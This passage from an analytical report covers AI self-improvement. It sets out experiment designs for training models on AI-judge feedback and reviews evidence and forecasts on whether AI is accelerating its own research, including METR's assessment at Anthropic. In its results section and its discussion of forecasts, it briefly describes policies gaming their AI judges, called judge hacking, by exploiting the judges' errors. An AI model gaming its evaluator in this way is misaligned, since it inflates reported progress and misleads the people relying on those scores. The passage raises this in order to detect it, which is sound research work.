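Fan and colleagues' intervals show how many test problems this requires. With 490 problems and eight answers to each, the standard error of a change was about 0.8 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 18 points per problem ($0.8 \times \sqrt{490}$). Since $\delta$ combines three scores and counts one of them twice, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{3}$ times as large if the errors are independent, or about 31 points per problem. With 2,000 problems, the standard error of $\delta$ is about 0.7 points, which is small enough.

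Differences between runs matter more than the choice of problems. In Strozzi's experiment, the change from the first gain to the second in one run differed from the four-run average by 3 points. The last column assumes that $\delta$ has a standard deviation of 3 points between runs and that the first three rounds together add 6 points. It gives the number of runs needed for an 80 percent chance of distinguishing each value of $r$ from 1 at the 5 percent level, ignoring the small error from the choice of problems.

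| True r | Gain in rounds 4–6 | δ | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | −5.2 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 3.1 | −2.9 | 11 |
| 1.1 | 8.0 | +2.0 | 20 |
| 1.2 | 10.4 | +4.4 | 6 |

Twelve runs of the main loop would detect an $r$ of 0.8 or 1.2 but would often miss 1.1. Six runs of each other arm would detect differences of about 4 points in the total gain. A pilot should replace the assumed 3 points with a measured value, because the number of runs needed grows with the square of that value.

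The swap tests use the judges from all twelve main runs, so each judge version is used to train 24 policies. If $r$ is 1.2 and the judge causes all of the growth, one round from the starting policy should add about 1.6 points with the round-0 judge, 2.8 with the round-3 judge and 4.9 with the round-6 judge. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points per trained policy, the experiment would almost certainly detect the round-6 judge's advantage over the round-0 judge.

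It is much harder to show that the advantage itself grows, as Chen and colleagues require for compounding. The judge's lead increases by 1.2 points in the first three rounds and by 2.1 in the next three. Detecting that 0.9-point difference reliably would take about 140 trainings per judge. At an $r$ of 1.5, the difference would be about 7 points, and 24 trainings would be plenty. The experiment can therefore confirm rapid compounding in the strict sense, but if compounding is slow, it can show only that the gains grew and that the judge improved.

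The five arms take 216 rounds and the swap tests another 72. If one round takes 12 hours on a machine with eight GPUs, four such machines would finish in 36 days.

### What each result would mean

The thresholds below use 95 percent intervals across runs and scores from the independent graders.

| Conclusion | Required result |
|---|---|
| Saturation | The gain in rounds 4–6 is consistent with zero, and the interval stays below 2 points |
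| Accumulation | The gain in rounds 4–6 is above zero |
| Compounding | δ is above zero in points and in log-odds, and later judges bring larger positive gains than the round-0 judge from the same policies |
| Transfer | Withheld domains gain more in the main loop than in the shuffled arm |

The upper limit for saturation matters because a noisy experiment can easily miss a real gain. If the interval for the gain runs from −1 to 4 points, the researchers need more runs before they can say whether the loop has stopped improving the model.

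The other arms help explain the result. If the main loop levels off while the external-check arm keeps improving, the judge is limiting progress. If both level off, better feedback would probably not help, and the limit lies in the policy, the problems or the update. If the loop accelerates but later judges show no advantage in the swap tests, the gain depends on the policy rather than the judge, as it did with policies A and B. Rising acceptance with flat independent scores points to judge hacking.

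Transfer can drive compounding only if it also makes later learning faster. The researchers can test this by training the policies from rounds 0 and 6 on one withheld domain, with answer keys and equal budgets, in twelve runs each. Because one policy may start with a higher score, they should compare how much training each needs to get from one fixed score to another, for example from 50 to 60 percent. If the round-6 policy needs less, practice in maths and programming has sped up its learning in the withheld domain. These runs would add 24 rounds, or three days on the same machines.

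## What the evidence means for forecasts of AI progress

People use "self-improvement" to mean either repeated training on AI feedback or a broader loop in which AI systems do some of the research that produces the next model, by writing code, running experiments and suggesting methods. The broader loop includes the first, since AI feedback is one of many methods that researchers can use and improve.

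*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that recursive improvement can happen across an organisation of people, agents, evaluators and computers, not just within one AI rewriting itself. The improvements from one cycle must add to the capacity for the next, and a larger role for AI in research does not by itself show that this is happening.

Gains from the training loop can level off without limiting the research loop. When gains stopped after a few rounds, the researchers had kept the training method fixed, and often the problem set too, but a developer can change the data, the method and the amount of compute between rounds.

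Suppose a method's gains on some capability index halve with every round and never total more than 4 points. If researchers replace it every six months with a new method that adds as much, the index rises by nearly 8 points a year as long as they keep finding new methods. If each better model also shortens the search for the next method by a tenth, the wait falls to 5.4 months, then 4.9, and progress accelerates even though every method levels off.

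### How forecasts join the two loops

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, connects the loops through iterated distillation and amplification. Amplification means using more computing power on a task, such as by letting a model think for longer or having many copies check each other's work. Distillation means training a new model to match the amplified results quickly and with little computing power. The developer then amplifies the new model and repeats the process. Self-judging has the same structure, with sampling and filtering as the amplification step.

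In the scenario, this procedure helps produce a superhuman coder in 2027. About 200,000 copies of it work on AI research, and algorithmic progress runs about four times as fast as it would without them. Kokotajlo and colleagues do not expect a larger effect at that stage because coding is only one part of research.

The scenario assumes that amplification will keep producing better answers as the model improves, but in Song and colleagues' experiments the gap had nearly closed after two or three rounds. It also assumes that models will become good enough at checking subjective work for the procedure to spread beyond maths and code. The evidence for that is thin, because most of the successful AI judges were trained using answer keys, human labels or a stronger model.

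### When progress would sustain itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would accelerate even if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. They start from a standard model of innovation. Let $A$ be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a developer needs half as much training compute to reach the same capability, and let $R$ be research effort. Then

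$$\dot{A} = R^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

where $\dot{A}$ is the rate at which efficiency improves, $\lambda$ reflects how much extra effort helps, and $\beta$ how quickly ideas get harder to find. The ratio $\lambda/\beta$ is the return to research. When it equals 1, doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency.

In the extreme case, AI does all the research, and doubling efficiency doubles research effort because the same chips can do twice as much. The table shows how many months each doubling of efficiency takes in this case if the first takes 12 and $\beta$ is 0.5.

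| Doubling | Return 0.8 | Return 1 | Return 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 2nd | 12.9 | 12.0 | 11.2 |
| 5th | 15.8 | 12.0 | 9.1 |
| 10th | 22.4 | 12.0 | 6.4 |

Full automation therefore does not guarantee acceleration. In the first column, progress slows down even though machines do everything, whereas Good wrote in 1965 that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Acceleration can also be gradual. With a return of 1.2, ten doublings take about seven and a half years.

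At present people do much of the research, so the model needs to know how much more research gets done when AI becomes more capable. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Their condition amounts to

$$L = \rho \times u \times k > 1$$

where $\rho$ is the return to research, $u$ is the proportional rise in research effort for each extra point on the index, and $k$ is the number of points gained when efficiency rises by a factor of $e$, or about 2.7. They take $\rho$ to be 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, and $k$ to be 6.5. The loop then sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 15 percent more productive ($1/6.5 \approx 0.15$).

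Cunningham and colleagues have only a rough estimate of $u$. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a later survey Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, so $L$ is about 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, but seem to be getting stronger.

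$L$ works here much as $r$ did for rounds of training. When $L$ is 0.56, an initial improvement of 1 percent eventually adds up to about 2.3 percent, so the loop speeds up progress but cannot keep accelerating it.

### How firm the estimate is

The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, surveyed technical workers in early 2026 and found a median self-reported gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate such gains.

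In a separate analysis, METR (2026) started from the eightfold rise in code written at Anthropic. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and the new code is as good as the old, a standard economic formula predicts that output rises by a factor of $8^{0.5}$, or about 2.8.

The return to research is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues used an estimate that pretraining efficiency triples each year, but they also list an estimate that efficiency across all of training grows tenfold a year. If research effort still triples, the higher estimate raises the return from 1 to about 2.1. Here is $L$ for each combination, with the productivity gain again spread over 16 points.

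| Productivity gain | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 2.8 times | 0.42 | 0.89 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |

The bottom right figure uses the same productivity gain as the published calculation but is above the threshold. The conclusion that the loop is too weak therefore depends partly on which estimate of algorithmic progress is right.

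Other corrections lower the figure. Research also needs computing power for experiments, so making people four times as productive does not produce four times as much research. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, the fourfold gain raises total effort by a factor of only 1.6, and $L$ falls to 0.19 using the lower estimate of algorithmic progress. OpenAI also reported that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than the calculation assumes, the return to research is lower.

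The gain per point could also have risen recently, which the average would not show. If the whole fourfold gain from AI came with the last 8 of the 16 points, each of those 8 was worth about 17 percent, which is over the threshold. To find out, a developer would have to measure research output with successive models, much as a swap test compares successive judges.

### What METR found at Anthropic

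The most direct evidence on the research loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026. METR staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, including the scores of unreleased models, and interviewed employees. They measured progress on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to passages quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

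METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it. If AI accounts for that share of the extra 0.9, or about 0.7, then AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

This is strong evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but it does not show that the loop sustains itself. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, if people and chips keep increasing at their old rates, a loop of constant strength $L$ eventually makes capability grow $1/(1-L)$ times as fast as it would without the loop. A speed-up of 1.7 then corresponds to an $L$ of about 0.42, and even a threefold speed-up corresponds to only 0.67. The rate of progress settles at a new, higher level if $L$ is below 1 and keeps rising if $L$ is above 1. One year of data cannot easily distinguish these cases, because a loop that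 became strong only recently will not yet have had its full effect.

The value of 0.42 is close to the 0.56 from the economic calculation, but their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. Both use versions of the same index and depend on a guess about how much AI helps, and Cunningham works at METR.

METR attached many caveats to its estimate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true speed-up could be from 1.3 to 3 times, that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other analyses of the scores give speed-ups of 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or its models may be less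 tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact the report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions match his own. He defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

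In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considers these answers very weak evidence. If they were accurate, the gap between 12 times for individuals and about 2 times for the company would suggest that something other than the speed of individual work limits the pace of research.

### Other reasons for faster progress

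Capabilities can accelerate because people find a better training method. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined. The data fitted best with one trend for reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before they answer, and another for other models. Reasoning models brought a single jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

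This only partly explains METR's result. Reasoning models arrived during METR's baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025. If progress sped up halfway through that period, the average understates how fast Anthropic was moving by the end, and some of the later "acceleration" had already happened.

Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, was another large step. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a statement, apparently from Anthropic's documentation, that the advances behind the model were made without significant help from the AI models available at the time. The statement adds that this is hard to substantiate publicly. METR also thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

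### What AI does well in research, and what it does badly

AI helps most with research tasks that are easy to check. According to the company reports that Cunningham and colleagues review, recent models usually beat people given 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging. In a comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for Anthropic's 2025 models. Studies of complete research projects found weaknesses in AI's judgement and execution. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's view that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

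Uneven ability of this kind can cause what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose pretraining and later training each account for half the cost of a model, and AI makes later training, including AI feedback, ten times as efficient. The total cost falls from 1 to $0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55$, so overall efficiency rises by a factor of 1.8. Making later training a hundred times as efficient raises this factor only to 1.98, and it cannot exceed 2 unless pretraining also improves.

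They also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The research loop needs only the narrow kind, so a developer could see rapid acceleration in code and maths while the same models improved slowly at work that is harder to check. The weak transfer from maths and code to medicine, law and finance makes this plausible.

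### What forecasters expect

Some observers think AI systems will soon be able to do AI research without humans. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help. METR saw no evidence of major obstacles to further progress over the next twelve months, but has little confidence in that conclusion.

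In work on AI feedback, the strongest support for this group's forecast would be evidence that training a judge on checkable tasks also makes it better at judging research ideas, which have no answer key. The closest result so far is that judging skill transfers between maths and code, both of which are checkable. The forecast would become less likely if stronger policies kept learning to exploit their judges' errors on hard problems. This matters for research because promising ideas are rare, and a lenient judge can overstate a policy's success most when the policy usually fails.

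Others expect bottlenecks. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reported that experts gave a median 20 percent chance that effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, would grow three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) gave a median of 8 percent. METR's figure of 1.9 for benchmark scores measures something different, but a near-doubling within a year probably makes the superforecasters' estimate look low.

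Cunningham and colleagues list several possible bottlenecks. New algorithms may help only with more training compute. In 2024 about 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute went on experiments and other work outside the final training runs, and faster researchers would need more compute for that work. Data, investment or permission to build data centres could also run short. Their calculation omits a slower feedback loop that would add to progress, in which companies earn more from better models and spend the money on more chips.

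Experiments with AI feedback can test on a small scale whether a lack of data limits AI progress. Training loops with answer keys also levelled off, which suggests that better judging would not be enough and makes a shortage of good problems or missing knowledge a more likely cause. A self-play system that kept improving for many rounds without documents, human examples or labels from a stronger model would be evidence against this view. R-Quest is not such a system, because it used a stronger model's labels and had almost stopped improving by its last rounds.

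A third group doubts that feedback from AI to AI research explains the recent acceleration at all. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered the idea that AI had tripled the speed of Anthropic's research, but thought other explanations were more plausible, including that Mythos was a larger model. He wrote before METR's study, which is now the best evidence against his view. Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, which would leave less for better algorithms to contribute.

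Findings that training mostly sharpens what a model can already do support doubts that self-improvement compounds, as does the large effect of random rewards on some Qwen models. Those doubts would weaken if a model trained only on its own judgments of its answers began to solve problems that it had missed in thousands of attempts before training. The test would need new problems to rule out memorization and checks of the model's reasoning to rule out lucky guesses. A failure would be evidence only against this training loop. Researchers can still speed up progress by using AI to find better training methods, even if no model ever learns anything new from its own judgments.
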